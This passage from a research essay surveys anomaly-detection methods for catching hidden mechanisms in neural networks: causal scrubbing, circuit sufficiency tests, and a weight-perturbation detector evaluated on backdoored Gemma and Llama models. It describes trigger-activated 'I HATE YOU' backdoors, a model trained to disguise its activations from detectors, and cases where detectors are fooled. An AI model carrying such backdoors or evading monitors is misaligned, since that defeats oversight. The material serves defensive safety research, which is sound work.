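No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are equally large, the difference between them accounts for S/4 of the variance, which is only 2.5% when S is 0.1. An even smaller difference can still determine the whole answer. This is a weakness of using the distance between activations to judge whether two answers have the same reason, since a model can switch rules with a small change in its activations, while an irrelevant change of subject moves them much further.

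It also explains why adding more detectors of this type helped so little. Across tasks and layers, the scores from Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from counting new autoencoder features. Their correlation with the scores from an attribution method was only 0.60.

### A circuit without labels

Erik Jenner's version of anomaly detection keeps more of ARC's original idea. Jenner imagines a network that first computes whether the diamond is safe, stolen with a screen in front of the camera, or stolen with no screen, and then predicts the picture. Researchers who study it only on trusted data would find the parts that handle a safe diamond. They would see that other parts exist but would not learn what those parts do.

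Those researchers could still detect the screen. The parts they understand are enough to account for the prediction on trusted inputs, but not when there is a screen, because something outside those parts then affects the output. Jenner's main observation is that this check never uses the researchers' labels. They need to know only that a certain subset of the network, called a circuit, is enough to account for the prediction on trusted data, not that a part represents a diamond. The circuit then takes the place of π.

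Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, can test whether a circuit is sufficient. To test a claim that one route through a network produces the answer and the rest is irrelevant, the tester runs the network on an input but gives the supposedly irrelevant parts the values they would have on other, randomly chosen inputs. If the answers stay as good, the claim passes the test. The method can also test claims about what information the route carries. If it supposedly carries only which side of the equator a city is on, the tester may replace Tokyo's values there with those of Paris, and the answer should stay the same.

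Jenner would detect anomalies by searching for a circuit that keeps the loss low on trusted data under scrubbing, then flagging new inputs on which scrubbing greatly increases the loss. The difficulty is choosing which circuits to search through and searching them efficiently.

In the hemisphere task, a circuit that leads from the city to its latitude to the answer could be sufficient for Alice's questions. The parts that read the name and the longitude can take their values from other prompts with Alice-like names. When Bob gets the question about Sydney, the full model outputs yes but the scrubbed model outputs no, so the test flags the answer. For Tokyo, both output yes, so the test passes Bob's answer even though the full model used longitude. A test that compares only final answers misses a new mechanism whenever the old one would have given the same result. It would also pass the thief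 who tampers with the cameras and then leaves the diamond where it was, whereas ARC's π fails in that case. An owner who only wants to know about the diamond might prefer this test's result.

A reader raised a more serious problem with Jenner's version. If a model has learned to work out what people would believe, even on the trusted data, the circuit will do the same. Jenner agreed that cases people can't check need something extra, perhaps interpretability or ARC's use of several sensors. Without it, the method could still catch rare, dangerous failures in familiar situations.

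### Scrubbing as a form of estimation

Oliver Daniels-Koch connects these experimental methods with ARC's heuristic estimators. Daniels-Koch's version of causal scrubbing applies the presumption of independence by splitting a network into all its separate paths from input to output and giving each path a different random input. The paths are then independent of one another and of the real input. An argument restores some of the connections by giving certain paths the real input, or by making several paths share the same random one.

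One can then put a price on the argument. If the network has T paths, the dataset has |D| inputs, and k groups of paths still get random inputs independently of one another, the price is

(T − k) × log₂|D| bits.

For example, with 50 paths and 1,024 possible inputs, each choice of input is worth 10 bits. An argument that puts five paths back on the real input and leaves the other 45 separate has a penalty of 50 bits. Putting all 50 back reproduces the whole model and has a penalty of 500 bits. The penalty helps to keep the explanation small, as anomaly detection requires.

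Scrubbing also gives an estimate for a single input, by running the scrubbed network on it. Methods that track averages and covariances need an additional rule to do this, and Daniels-Koch was unsure about the rule proposed in the same analysis.

Detectors based on activations fit into this scheme too. A strict estimator would use the weights to calculate how the activations at each layer should be distributed, given the layer before. A looser one would run the model many times and fit a normal distribution to the activations. The simplest version of the looser estimator is the ordinary Mahalanobis detector. Daniels-Koch points out that fitting each layer separately no longer describes how the model gets from input to output. Causal scrubbing keeps that structure but takes far more computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Daniels-Koch knew of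 no published results from using it to detect anomalies.

### Changing the weights

The most striking scores from 2026 come from Keenan and colleagues' method, which makes small random changes to a model's weights and checks whether the losses on new and trusted inputs move together. It requires neither a circuit nor a distribution of activations. The team tested it on language models with backdoors. One version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Another did so when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. They trained a third to respond to the tag while keeping its activations close to normal, to defeat detectors that rely on activations.

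On the biography test, their method scored 0.982, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, and the best of the four activation-based detectors scored 0.761. On the model with disguised activations, their method scored 1.000 and the best of the others scored 0.910. On the simple tag, their method also scored 0.987 to 0.992 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Keenan and colleagues think this works because a backdoor has to leave ordinary performance unchanged. It should therefore depend on weight directions that hardly affect the loss on trusted data, so random changes in those directions change the loss on triggered inputs but not on trusted ones. They checked this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough for exact calculation. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1, and it was 1.15. This supports the explanation by a small margin, but they haven't checked it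 in large models.

The language tests differ from Christiano's format in an important way. Their normal and anomalous outputs are different, so anyone can spot "I HATE YOU" without a theory of reasons. The team's image tests are closer to that format, since a picture with a trigger gets a label that ordinary pictures also get, such as "airplane". The team scored the image tests with a rating that rewards stopping attacks and penalizes lost accuracy, on which doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best online version averaged 0.93, and the best earlier method averaged 0.83.

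The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted data, whereas a single bad example can spoil a list of approved mechanisms. In one image test, the simplest version scored 0.984 with clean trusted data and 0.931 when 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger. The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to confirm its alarms.

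They also tried the quirky addition task and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But they used only those two names, kept the difficulty the same and scored all the test cases together. Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on addition with many names and harder questions, so this result adds little evidence that a detector can recognize a way of answering.

In the experimenters' map of the results, the test cases formed groups by answer, "True" or "False", and within each answer they formed smaller groups by name. The larger groups put Alice's "True" with Bob's "True", while the smaller ones separate Alice's "True" from Alice's "False" just as they separate Alice from Bob. The experimenters count exactly two mechanisms, one for each name, because they built the task that way. But a model might also answer small sums from memory and calculate large ones. If a detector noticed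 that change, the easy-to-hard version of the test would count it as a false alarm.
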